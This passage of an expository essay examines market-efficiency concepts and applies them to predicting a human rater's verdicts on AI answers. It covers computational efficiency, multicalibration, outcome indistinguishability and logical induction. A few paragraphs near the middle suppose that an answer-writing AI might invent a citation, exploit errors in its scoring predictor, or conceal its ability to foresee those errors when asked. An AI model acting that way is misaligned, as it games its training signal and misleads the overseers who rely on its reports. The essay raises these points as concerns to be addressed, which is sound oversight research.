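*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. The same market might then be efficient for someone trading from home but not for a hedge fund with powerful computers.

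Their model has a single good whose price changes follow a repeating pattern. A trader with memory $m$ sees the last $m$ changes and bets on a rise, bets on a fall, or doesn't bet. Suppose the pattern is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader with a memory of two who has just seen −1 and then 1 should bet on a fall, which happens two times out of three.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for every $m$, there is a market that is efficient for traders with memory $m$ but not for those with memory $m+1$. For $m = 1$, they use a market that repeats a three-day pattern, with new coin tosses each time. On each of the first two days, the price moves up or down by 1 according to an independent coin toss. The third day's change is the product of the first two, so the price rises if they were in the same direction and falls if they were in opposite directions.

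A trader who remembers only yesterday's change learns nothing from it on any day. Even the third change is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the second one was. But a trader who remembers two changes can bet on their product, which always wins on the third day and wins half the time on the other two, or two times out of three overall. The trader doesn't need to know which day of the pattern it is. For larger $m$, the pattern has $m+1$ coin tosses followed by their product. The errors in Omar's forecasts had a similar structure when he wanted the length to suit the question, since neither feature was useful without the other.

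Memory in this model is a limit on the trader's capacity to use the price history, which is public. One could object that it is a limit on information, because a trader with a memory of one is equivalent to a trader with unlimited memory who only ever sees yesterday's price. For someone judging a claim of efficiency, whether the claim mentions the limit matters more than how the limit is classified.

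Hasanhodzic and colleagues also let trades affect prices. A correct bet makes that day's price change smaller, while a wrong one makes it larger. In the seven-day pattern above, the trader who bets on a fall before the final rise of 2 turns it into a rise of 3. When the best strategy trades repeatedly, the errors sometimes grow into a bubble. In one example, this happens with a memory of two but not with a memory of three. In another, a random pattern of twenty changes turns into a bubble after sixteen rounds of trading with a memory of three. They report that bubbles often arose in the markets they generated, but they don't prove how often to expect them.

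They do prove that traders with more memory can gain from the presence of traders with less. They construct a market with two moments that look identical to the high-memory trader but lead to opposite price changes, so it can't profit from either. A low-memory trader then exploits an earlier price change, but only before one of the two moments, and this shrinks that earlier change from 30 to 29. The high-memory trader can now tell the moments apart, and its gain per repetition of the pattern rises from 2 to 4. Its gain would have stayed at 2 if another high-memory trader had gone first.

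This doesn't carry over directly to forecasts of Omar's verdicts. If a weak reasoner replaces each forecast with the best estimate from its own information, a stronger reasoner that has the same information and more will have no more squared error left to remove than before. The high-memory trader gains because the low-memory trader's bets change the prices, while correcting a forecast needn't change what Omar decides.

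Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, connects market efficiency to the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

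Maymin considers a trader who can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out on each of $n$ days, which makes $3^n$ possible strategies. Checking whether one of them would have made money takes a single pass through the data. But even twenty days allow about 3.5 billion strategies, and a year of trading days allows about $10^{119}$. If there is no shortcut, past prices may contain profitable patterns that all the world's computers together couldn't find. Maymin concludes that markets should become less efficient as price histories grow longer or more detailed. He reports that the returns to momentum strategies, which buy shares that have recently risen, confirm this when he divides them by how much data was available. He also argues the converse, that one could use an efficient market to solve hard problems by encoding them as orders to trade.

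On his account, the majority view in finance contradicts the majority view in computer science. Most finance professors in one survey, which had nearly 650 usable responses, believed that past prices can't predict future ones in the American stock market. In a poll of 100 theorists, only 9% thought that P equals NP.

But the search can be easy even when there are many strategies. With hindsight, some strategy always wins every day, so Maymin requires a strategy to depend only on the last $t$ price moves. One can then find the most profitable strategy without trying them all, by looking up what usually followed each sequence of $t$ moves. Hasanhodzic and colleagues point out that the best strategies in their model are easy to compute in this way. The difficulty must therefore come from the further technical assumptions in Maymin's proof, so his conclusion is only as convincing as those assumptions.

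Whether P equals NP is also a question about how difficulty grows as problems become larger without limit, but someone judging a claim about 1,000 answers needs to know how much searching the reference reasoner could do in a week. Maymin recognises that this amount varies, and suggests that a century ago all investors together may have lacked the computing power to find even a simple anomaly.

Two constructions in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) show why we can't avoid choosing a level of computing power by claiming efficiency relative to every possible program. The first construction takes any trading program that makes no random choices and always returns an exact position, and builds a second program that generates prices by running the trader and then moving the price against it. The price falls by a fixed percentage if the trader holds the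 share and rises by the same percentage if the trader has bet against it. For example, suppose the trader holds one share, then bets against one share, then does nothing. If the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each time, it goes to 90, 99 and then 108.9, and the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing.

The second construction favors the trader. If the prices come from a known program and change every day, a trader can run that program, see the next change and profit every time. Neither side can always win, because each construction needs the opponent's program to be fixed first. Svozil describes the proofs as a restatement of known ideas rather than a new impossibility theorem.

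Both constructions have counterparts for a predictor. As with Christiano's self-referring quantities, a perverse judge could approve an answer exactly when the forecast is below 50%. This makes every forecast wrong, so no predictor is efficient for every possible judge. And if Omar's verdicts followed some program, another program could run it and predict every error in the forecasts. Efficiency relative to all programs would then require perfect forecasts.

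Even if his verdicts followed no rule, a program could contain a list of the 1,000 verdicts. Nobody could have written that program beforehand except by luck, but someone who searched for a successful reasoner after seeing the verdicts might find something close to it. One therefore has to choose the reference reasoner before knowing the outcomes. Research on trading rules shows how much this can matter. Of the 92 studies from 1988 to 2004 that Park and Irwin reviewed, 58 found that rules based on past prices were profitable, 24 found that they weren't, and 10 had mixed results. But Park and Irwin warn that most of the studies had testing problems, including choosing the rules or the search technologies after the fact.

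### A program that foresaw professional forecasters' errors

Skilled, well-informed people can still make errors that a program could foresee. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, compared economic forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters, corporate executives and households with those of a machine-learning program. The program used hundreds of pieces of economic information, all available to the respondents by the survey's deadline. It also used the survey forecast, in case the respondents had private information or judgement that the public data didn't contain. It had to choose its variables and settings without hindsight and then predict outcomes it hadn't seen.

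The program's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than those of every type of respondent over long periods. The gap was sometimes large, especially in the last five years of the data, from the second quarter of 2013 to the second quarter of 2018. In those years, the median professional forecast of economic growth was too high by an average of 38% of actual growth and was 18% less accurate than the program's. Professionals also persistently overestimated inflation, and their inflation forecasts were 37% less accurate than the program's. All types of respondent gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to public data.

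These forecasts were therefore inefficient relative to a program that had the public data and the forecasts. A lack of computing power can't have been the only reason. Bianchi and colleagues note that the professionals' errors were larger at the end of the period than at the beginning, which is hard to explain if the only problem was how much information people could process.

The program failed to detect the Great Recession as it happened, and its errors then were about as large as the professionals'. Such errors don't count against the professionals' efficiency relative to the program, because the program couldn't avoid them either. Bianchi and colleagues also find smaller biases than some earlier studies that used information from after the event. Almost any forecaster would look inefficient relative to a reasoner with that information.

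The test kept hindsight out of the data, but hindsight may have influenced the choice of method. The program could have used the data of 2013 in 2013, but it is unclear whether anyone then would have thought of building it. If not, the forecasts might still have been efficient in Timmermann and Granger's sense, relative to the models available at the time. The result shows what it was possible to foresee with that information, which is a more demanding standard than what the forecasters' contemporaries would have foreseen.

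### Does a claim cover reasoners who know less?

If a predictor is efficient relative to a well-informed reasoner, one would expect it to be efficient relative to anyone who knows less. On the frequency version, this is a theorem. Let $I_S$ be the information of the better-informed reasoner and $I_W$ that of the less-informed one. Both include the prediction, and $I_S$ includes everything in $I_W$. If the predictor is efficient relative to the better-informed reasoner, then $E(Y-P \mid I_S) = 0$, and therefore

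$$E(Y-P \mid I_W) = E\big[\,E(Y-P \mid I_S) \mid I_W\,\big] = E[\,0 \mid I_W\,] = 0.$$

The first step holds because every group of cases that the less-informed reasoner can pick out consists of smaller groups that the better-informed one can pick out. The average error in the large group is the weighted average of the smaller groups' average errors, so if the errors average zero in each smaller group, they average zero in the large group too.

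Suppose the predictor starts forecasting 80% for long answers and 60% for short ones. These forecasts are right for each length, so they are also right on average over all the answers. The reverse doesn't follow, since the original 70% forecasts were right on average but wrong for each length. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) reports a parallel result that Jarrow and Larsson proved for markets in 2012. Reducing the information available to traders preserves efficiency, but adding to it generally doesn't.

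The theorem assumes both reasoners can use everything they know. Real people can't, so the stronger reasoner must also have at least as much computing power as the weaker one and be able to think of every model the weaker one can. Barucca and Morone consider traders who all have the same information but differ in how well they work out what it implies, and only the more capable ones find the profitable trades. The professional forecasters had access to the program's data as well as their own judgement, but the program could still predict their errors.

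One person is often a stronger reasoner than another in some respects and weaker in others. Omar's manager may know more about the answers than the receptionist does, but only the receptionist hears Omar complain about them at lunch. A predictor may therefore be efficient relative to the manager but not relative to the receptionist.

The theorem fails for the subjective version, where efficiency means that the reasoner defers to the prediction, even if both reasoners draw perfect conclusions from what they know. Suppose Omar approved only half of the answers to which an old, overconfident version of the predictor gave a 70% chance of approval. An engineer has just installed a corrected version, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. A new colleague knows about both versions but thinks each is equally likely to be running. When they see a 70% forecast for an answer, the engineer puts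 the chance of approval at 70% and the colleague puts it at 60%, assuming both versions were equally likely to give that forecast. The engineer defers and the colleague doesn't, although the engineer knows everything that the colleague knows.

The proof doesn't apply because the colleague averages over a possibility the engineer has ruled out. The frequency version concerns only the forecasts the predictor actually makes. These now come from the corrected version, so they are efficient relative to both people, whatever the colleague suspects. The colleague would defer if they were sure that the engineer knew which version was running and would defer to it.

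Christiano accepts a similar limit on his dominance condition in *Towards formalizing universality*. Google's engineers might believe that their AI serves a user's interests reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. So a developer's confidence in a predictor isn't enough to make users confident in it, even if the developer knows far more than they do. Users need their own evidence or a reason to trust the developer.

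### Comparing the candidates

The choice of reference reasoner affects both what people could do if the claim were true and who could test it. The commenter on Arbital was willing to choose an ordinary graduate. This is a weak standard, but almost anyone could check it by paying a hundred graduates to mark which forecasts they expect to be too high or too low, then comparing the marks with Omar's verdicts. If the graduates do no better than chance, Omar's firm has a good reason not to let untrained staff adjust the forecasts. It would be unwise to stop specialists too, because a tax lawyer, for example, might see that Omar will reject an answer that cites a law that no longer applies.

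Omar himself could also be the reference reasoner, but only before he reads the answer, because afterwards he knows his verdict and therefore the forecast's error. If the predictor is efficient relative to him at that point, he can use its forecasts instead of his own first impressions to decide which answers to read. Only he can check whether it is, by writing down whether he expects each forecast to be too high or too low and then reading the answer. But this could bias the result, because after writing that a forecast is too high, he might read the answer more critically and reject it for that reason.

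A claim about the best human institution, such as a specialist forecasting firm, is much stronger. If it were true, no existing group of people could improve the forecasts, and a company could stop holding meetings to adjust them. But checking the claim would take a lot of the institution's time, and outsiders would have to trust that it had made a serious effort. Outsiders would also have to know which institution was best, and even that institution might lack what the receptionist knows. The errors that Bianchi and colleagues found show that a program might foresee something that a large group of professionals missed.

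Choosing a person with current AI tools as the reference reasoner gives a more realistic test of whether anyone will outguess the predictor in practice. They could ask a language model to write a program that searches every pair of features, and so find that Omar wants the length to suit the question. If people with these tools can't foresee the predictor's errors, a company can expect that its users won't either, at least for now. Anyone with the same tools and data can repeat the test.

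But the claim gets harder to satisfy whenever the tools improve. Barucca and Morone argue that cheap AI systems will force traders to meet higher standards of efficiency, because these systems can learn large classes of models. This is a hypothesis about markets rather than a measurement, but the same could happen to predictors of human judgement. Anyone making such a claim should therefore state the tools and the date, and the claim should be retested when better tools come out.

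A predictor that is efficient relative to the AI system that writes the answers would be especially valuable. The system could not then predict which kinds of answer the predictor would score too high, which would remove one worry about using the scores to train the system. But the system may have relevant information that the predictor lacks. For example, it may have invented a citation and be able to tell that Omar will look it up.

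The system's developers could check the claim by asking the system to predict the errors and rewarding it for correct predictions. If it succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails, it may have been unable to foresee the errors, or it may have concealed what it could foresee. An outsider would need access to the system to run the same check, and would face the same doubt.

To deal with the difference in ability, Christiano proposes a family of overseers in which more complex programs face more powerful overseers, because no fixed question-answering system can be better informed than every program. In the practical version, the overseer can also use the program as a hint, for example by inspecting a transcript of its work. This would give a predictor some of the information it would otherwise lack. Christiano treats it as an open question whether any such family succeeds.

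Finally, one can choose a class of programs, such as all the rules that use at most two of twenty yes-or-no features of an answer. Researchers make claims of this kind in work on multicalibration and logical induction. Such a claim means only that no rule in the class can improve the forecasts, but someone with the data can check it without trusting anyone's effort or honesty. The 190 pairs of features define 760 groups of answers, and a computer can calculate the average error in each almost instantly.

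The amount of data limits how large the class can be. If the rules can use all twenty features at once, they define more than a million groups, most of which would contain none of the 1,000 answers. The choice of features also limits what the check can detect. If nobody listed whether an answer opens with an apology, the predictor could pass against every rule in the class and still make errors that an attentive colleague would foresee. Pairing this check with one that uses people and current AI tools therefore makes sense, since they can look for features that aren't on the list.

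## Asking what would correct a foreseeable error

When traders can foresee an error in a share price, their trades tend to remove it. A predictor has no traders, so anyone who claims it is efficient should be able to explain what else corrects its foreseeable errors.

### How a market removes an error

Suppose people could bet on whether Omar will approve each answer. Each contract pays one dollar if he approves the answer and nothing if he rejects it, and at first every contract trades at 70 cents. Nadia has read many of his verdicts and notices that he approves 80% of long answers and 60% of short ones.

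She starts buying contracts on long answers. This uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises, and she stops when it reaches 80 cents because she has nothing left to gain. Then Omar reads the answers and the contracts pay out. If she bought 100 contracts at an average of 75 cents, she spent 75 dollars and collects about 80. For short answers, she sells contracts she doesn't own, which obliges her to pay a dollar for each answer Omar approves. Her selling pushes the price down to 60 cents. If she sold 100 at an average of 65 cents, she received 65 dollars and pays out about 60.

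The prices are right before Omar has read anything. The payout matters because Nadia expected it when she traded. It also weeds out people who are wrong about Omar, since someone who bets that he hates long answers will lose money until they have too little left to affect the price. Nadia doesn't have to convince the other traders, because her trades move the price even if they think her theory is silly.

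For this to work, the market needs the following.

- **Entry.** Nadia must be allowed to trade. If only Omar's managers can, and none of them has noticed the pattern, the price will not reflect it.
- **Capital.** With ten dollars she could buy 14 contracts, which might not move the price at all.
- **A way to bet against the price.** If nobody can sell a contract they don't own, Nadia can correct the long answers but not the short ones.
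- **Settlement.** Omar has to give a verdict, and someone has to pay out on it. If he never reads the answer, a contract is worth only what the next buyer will pay, and Nadia gains nothing from knowing his taste.

### Errors that are too expensive to correct

Even with all of this in place, some errors will remain. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, separates the question of whether anyone can forecast a price change from the question of whether anyone can profit from the forecast. In simplified form, a trader's net gain is

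$$\text{net gain} = \text{expected gain} - C - I - K.$$

The expected gain is what the trader expects to make beyond the ordinary return. $C$ is the cost of trading (such as fees), $I$ is how far the trader's own orders move the price against them, and $K$ is the cost of tying up or borrowing the capital. Competition pushes the net gain to zero or below for the next trader who might join in, but the expected gain before costs can stay positive. If Nadia pays a fee of 4 cents per contract, she will stop buying at 76 cents, and the contracts on long answers will stay 4 cents too cheap.

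Finding the error also takes time and money. In a well-known 1980 argument that Noguer i Alonso relies on, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded from this that prices have to be wrong by enough to make correcting them worthwhile. If prices left nothing to predict, nobody would pay to gather information, and then prices could not reflect it. If Nadia can trade only one contract on each of the 1,000 answers, at an average gain of 5 cents, the pattern is worth 50 dollars to her, and she would not spend three days reading old verdicts for that. Barucca and Morone's hypothesis that cheap AI systems will make markets more efficient is partly a claim that this search is becoming less expensive.

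A trader who finds an error may also be unable to wait for it to disappear. This is one of the limits to arbitrage that Shleifer and Vishny described in 1997. Suppose Nadia borrows money to buy contracts at 70 cents, and then a false rumour about Omar pushes the price to 50. The contracts are now a better bargain, but her lender sees a loss of 20 cents on each one and wants the money back. She has to sell at 50 cents, which pushes the price even further from 80. Noguer i Alonso makes a similar point about shares that look cheap by long-run measures. The forecast may be good, but the losses can continue for longer than the investor is able to hold the shares.

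In Yudkowsky's example from the 2016 American presidential election, the PredictIt betting market at one point gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning while Betfair, a larger international market, gave her 80%. In principle, one could buy a Clinton contract on PredictIt for 60 cents and a Trump contract on Betfair for 20, and collect a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at 850 dollars, Americans couldn't freely use the overseas market, and income tax would take more than a third of any gain. Yudkowsky calculated that buying Clinton contracts on PredictIt would earn him little more than 30 dollars, and did not think it worth the trouble. Everyone could see that at least one of the two prices was wrong, but the error persisted.

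### Inexploitable prices

Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable if nobody can profit from its errors. An efficient market is inexploitable because it has no foreseeable errors. But a market can also be inexploitable because people who see its errors have no way to bet on them.

His main example is housing. Suppose 10,000 houses are for sale in a town where 20,000 buyers believe prices can only rise. They bid against each other until half of them give up. Ten thousand fund managers may correctly expect the local oil business to collapse and bring down house prices, but they can't sell houses they don't own, so they can only stay away. An owner can sell, but only once. Houses can therefore stay overpriced for a long time, but a clearly underpriced house won't stay underpriced, because any of the managers could buy it.

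Start-ups have the same problem. When investors put 41 million dollars into Color Labs, a photo-sharing company, many onlookers predicted that it would fail. It did, and its team went to Apple for 7 million. The onlookers earned nothing from their prediction, because there was no way to bet against shares in a start-up.

We can therefore sometimes predict which errors will persist in a market. If people can buy contracts but can't bet that a price is too high, the remaining errors will mostly be overestimates. In the market for Omar's verdicts, contracts on long answers would rise to 80 cents, while those on short answers would stay at 70. Someone who concluded that the prices were efficient only because the market was inexploitable would be wrong about half of the answers.

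### What training corrects

Training corrects some of a predictor's foreseeable errors. During training, a program compares the model's forecasts with Omar's past verdicts and adjusts the model to make the errors smaller. If the forecasts for long answers are too low on average, raising them reduces the total error, so training tends to raise them. This correction relies on the recorded verdicts and doesn't require anyone to have capital or a licence to trade.

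But training can only correct an error that shows up in the data. If Omar has never judged an answer about a new product, what he would say about one has no effect on training. If he changed his mind about long answers last month and the data are older, training will fit the model to his old taste.

The model also has to be able to represent the correction. If Omar wants the length to suit the question, a model that can only add or subtract points for length, and separately for the type of question, does best by forecasting 70% for everything, however much data it has.

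Errors in small groups are easy to miss for a different reason. If 10 of the 1,000 answers are about tax law and their forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average, correcting this reduces the total squared error by $10 \times 0.2^2 = 0.4$. The total is around 200, so a training process with limited capacity may do better by improving the forecasts for answers on common topics. In a market, however, a tax lawyer could profit from trading those ten contracts if the stakes were high enough.

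The largest difference comes after training ends. A user who then notices that the forecasts for short answers are too high can adjust for this herself, but other users will still see the uncorrected forecasts unless she tells the developer and the developer retrains or patches the model. She has little reason to report the error and may have a reason not to. If her firm pays staff according to the predicted approval of what they write, she can earn more by writing short answers and keeping quiet. Profiting from an error in a market tends to correct it, but she could profit from this one for years without changing the forecasts.

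So the argument that makes people confident in share prices does not automatically apply to a trained predictor, and somebody has to build a substitute. Two bodies of mathematics describe possible substitutes, one with an auditor who looks for errors and patches them, and the other with imaginary traders.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses unfair predictions. In its example, a bank's algorithm predicts who will repay a mortgage. Most people in a certain community are unlikely to repay, so the algorithm focuses on other people and gives everyone in the community the same low probability. These predictions can be perfectly calibrated over the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who would have repaid.

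Their remedy is to require calibration within many groups at once. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups, which may overlap, and let $\alpha$ be a tolerance such as 0.05. Write $x_i$ for the forecast for case $i$ and $p_i^*$ for its true probability. For a group $S$ and a forecast value $v$, let $S_v$ be the members of $S$ whose forecast is $v$. The predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$,

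$$\left|\, v - \text{average of } p_i^* \text{ over } S_v \,\right| \leq \alpha.$$

The exact definition allows exceptions for a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some of the sets $S_v$ may be too small to check. Apart from these exceptions and the tolerance, the definition is the frequency version of efficiency for a reasoner who sees the forecast and can tell whether a case belongs to any one of the groups.

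The algorithm that produces such a predictor is simple.

1. Start with some forecast for every case. The published version starts at 50% for everyone, but one can also start with the output of an existing model.
2. Pick a group and a forecast level, for instance the long answers with forecasts near 70%. Skip the combination if it contains too few cases.
3. Compare the average forecast in that set with the proportion of good outcomes.
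4. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, add it to every forecast in the set, without going below 0% or above 100%.
5. Continue until a complete pass through all groups and levels changes nothing.

In Omar's original answers, the auditor finds 500 long ones with a forecast of 70%. Omar approved 400 of them, or 80%, so the patch closes the gap by raising all 500 forecasts 10 percentage points. A second patch lowers the forecasts for the 500 short ones to 60%. On the next pass, neither group has a gap.

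With overlapping groups it isn't obvious that this ever ends. Raising the forecasts for long answers also raises them for every technical answer that happens to be long, so a patch to one group can spoil another that was fine. The process can't go round in circles, though, because every patch makes the forecasts more accurate overall. Suppose a set contains $n$ cases with outcomes $y_i$, and the average gap between outcome and forecast is $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ to each forecast reduces the total squared error by

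$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2 - \sum_i (y_i - x_i - \delta)^2 = 2\delta \cdot n\delta - n\delta^2 = n\delta^2.$$

For the long answers this is $500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$. The total squared error of the 70% forecasts is 210, and the two patches reduce it to 205 and then 200. If the auditor patches only sets of at least 50 answers with gaps of at least five points, each patch removes at least 0.125. Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be at most 1,680 patches, however many groups are on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the distance to the true probabilities instead of the outcomes and allow for sampling error, but their proof has the same structure.

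This argument also proves that patching can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its expected squared error by more than a small multiple of the tolerance. If the patches change the forecasts a lot, the new forecasts are more accurate.

The guarantee is harder to achieve with limited data. After each patch, the sets the auditor checks next depend on what the same data showed earlier, so the auditor can end up fitting chance patterns. Collecting new verdicts for every check would avoid this, but would require many more of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put a filter between the algorithm and the data. The algorithm submits its current average forecast for a set. If the forecast is close enough, the filter only confirms it. Otherwise, the filter returns a deliberately imprecise estimate of the right value. Because the algorithm learns so little about individual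 cases, its patches hold up on cases it hasn't seen.

Even so, the number of verdicts they need grows in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{C}| / (\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the size of the smallest group as a fraction of all cases. Adding groups raises this number slowly, because only the logarithm matters, but with both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at 0.1, the rest of the expression comes to ten million. This is a worst-case bound with unstated constants, and a real audit may do well with far fewer verdicts. However, someone with 1,000 verdicts can't cite the theorem as proof that their patched predictor will stay calibrated, and should check it on new answers.

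Searching for the errors can also be slow, because the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method is much faster in general. The search can be faster if the groups have a structure that a learning algorithm can exploit. The auditor therefore still has to do the work of noticing errors, which traders do in a market.

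They also discuss which complaints an auditor should take seriously. In their example, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, a year in advance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's two sunny days got a much more pessimistic forecast than B's sunny days, though they were just as sunny. She is right that the forecasts for those two days were too high. But nobody could have picked out those days beforehand, so "A's sunny days" isn't a group the forecaster could have been asked to get right.

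### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the list of groups with a class of tests. Pick one of Omar's answers at random. Then either attach the verdict he really gave or make up a verdict by tossing a coin weighted according to the forecast, so that a 70% forecast gives an approval 70% of the time. A test is a program that looks at the answer and the verdict and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor passes if no test in the class outputs 1 noticeably more often for real verdicts than for invented ones, or the other way round:

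$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\right| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } A \text{ in the class.}$$

Here $i$ is the answer, $o_i^*$ is the real verdict, $\tilde{o}_i$ is the invented one and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

One test outputs 1 if the answer is long and the verdict is an approval. With real verdicts, it outputs 1 for 40% of answers. With verdicts simulated from the 70% forecasts, it outputs 1 for 35%, since half the answers are long and 70% of those get an approval. The five-point difference shows the error, and dividing it by the proportion of answers that are long gives the ten-point gap between the forecast and the actual approval rate for long answers. After the patch, both figures are 40%.

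Any group defines a test in this way, and any such test defines two groups: the cases for which it would output 1 after an approval, and those for which it would output 1 after a rejection. So for simple tests, the new definition mostly changes the language. It becomes more demanding when the tests get more access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival.

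- The board sees only patients and outcomes. Passing is then equivalent to having the right average forecast in each group.
- The board also sees the forecast for each patient. Passing is then equivalent to multicalibration.
- The board can also ask the program for forecasts on other patients, including invented ones.
- The board can read the program's code.

A claim of efficiency starts at the second level because its information set includes the prediction. A colleague who can feed edited answers to Omar's predictor and watch the forecast change is at the third level. At the second level, the predictor needs to be only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the tests, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. At the third, the known construction multiplies the size by about $q^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, where $q$ is the number of questions a test may ask. If we ignore constants, a tolerance of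 0.1 and ten questions give a factor of 100 at the second level and $10^{100}$ at the third.

The reason is that a tester can use the predictor as a calculator. Suppose the predictor has to solve some easy problems to pass one test. A second test can ask the predictor for those answers, combine them to solve harder problems, and check the predictor's forecasts against the solutions. A third test can build on the second, and so on. Each test does little computation itself, but the predictor has to get harder and harder problems right. Dwork and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, no construction can avoid this growth in difficulty in general. They take this as a reason to let outside auditors query risk-prediction software freely instead of giving them a file of past predictions, because auditors can run much stronger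 tests with query access.

As before, an auditor looks for a test that the predictor fails, uses it to update the forecasts, and repeats. The same argument about squared distance shows that the process eventually stops. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also allows tests that make random choices, and mentions versions in which a test is applied to several cases at once.

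A predictor can pass every test and still be far from the truth. Suppose that half the answers are certain to be approved and half are certain to be rejected, but no program in the class can distinguish the two groups. A forecast of 50% for every answer passes every test, although the right forecast is always either 0% or 100%. Dwork and colleagues point out that one can build a forecast that survives very thorough checking, but that this forecast may be a false model. A claim of efficiency can still hold in that case, because it doesn't assert that the forecasts are close to the truth.

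The tests are also limited by the recorded features. No test can detect Omar's dislike of opening apologies if the file on each answer doesn't mention them. Someone has to think of the missing feature first. Dwork and colleagues then suggest adding it, keeping the current predictor as the starting point, and auditing again with tests that can use the new feature. Each addition that exposes a substantial error also leads to substantial progress, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

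### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market as a mathematical device, with no real traders. The aim is a good way to assign probabilities to statements that are already true or false but that nobody has had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

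In this setting, a program publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement on each day. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true. A separate process, like a community of mathematicians, slowly publishes proofs. A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell at today's prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

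On any day, one can work out what a trader's holdings would be worth in each of the situations that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit:

$$\left\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) : n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)\right\} \text{ is bounded below but not above.}$$

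Here $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$ at the prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$, including the cash it pays or receives. $D_n$ is the set of statements proved by day $n$, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is the set of situations $\mathbb{W}$ consistent with them. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A program whose prices satisfy this criterion is a logical inductor.

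For example, suppose the price of a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks another 50 cents each day until the proof appears. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so each new purchase gains 50 cents for certain. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses stop growing while its gains keep growing without limit.

A trader can also profit without waiting for a statement to be settled. Suppose that neither of two statements can be proved, but somebody proves that at least one of them is true. If shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for 5 dollars and hold shares worth at least 10 dollars. In a market like Nadia's, by contrast, the profit comes from a payout.

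Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that publishes proofs. Their algorithm sets each day's prices by taking into account how traders would respond, so nobody has to correct the prices afterwards. One obstacle is a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, like the perverse judge who approves an answer only if the forecast is below 50%. A trader who could react to the exact price would buy the statement below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, so no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so that between the price at which a trader buys and the price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

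Many attractive properties follow from this criterion. The prices become consistent with each other in the limit. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach a dollar, often long before the proofs arrive. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. These properties all hold because a trader who knew the pattern could otherwise get rich. This is close to efficiency relative to every polynomial-time program at once, a much larger class of reasoners than any audit could check.

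But the criterion only forbids unlimited profits. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, a trader could make only a finite amount from those days, so the criterion would still hold. It therefore doesn't protect somebody who uses the prices on day 500,000. It rules out any error that some polynomial-time trader could go on exploiting forever, but it doesn't set a date by which the error must be gone. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they arrive, and they call the algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of how to handle this kind of uncertainty.

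Vovk and Shafer (2001), in *Game-Theoretic Capital Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, use a related idea with a finite limit. Their version of the efficient market hypothesis is that a speculator with limited means will not beat a market index by a substantial factor. To derive a prediction, they look for a strategy that never goes into debt and guarantees that either the predicted event happens or the speculator ends up with at least $1/\alpha$ times what the index would have earned. For $\alpha = 0.01$, anyone very confident that a speculator will not beat the index a hundredfold should be equally confident that the event will happen. Vovk and Shafer do not need to assume that prices are random or that investors have any particular beliefs.

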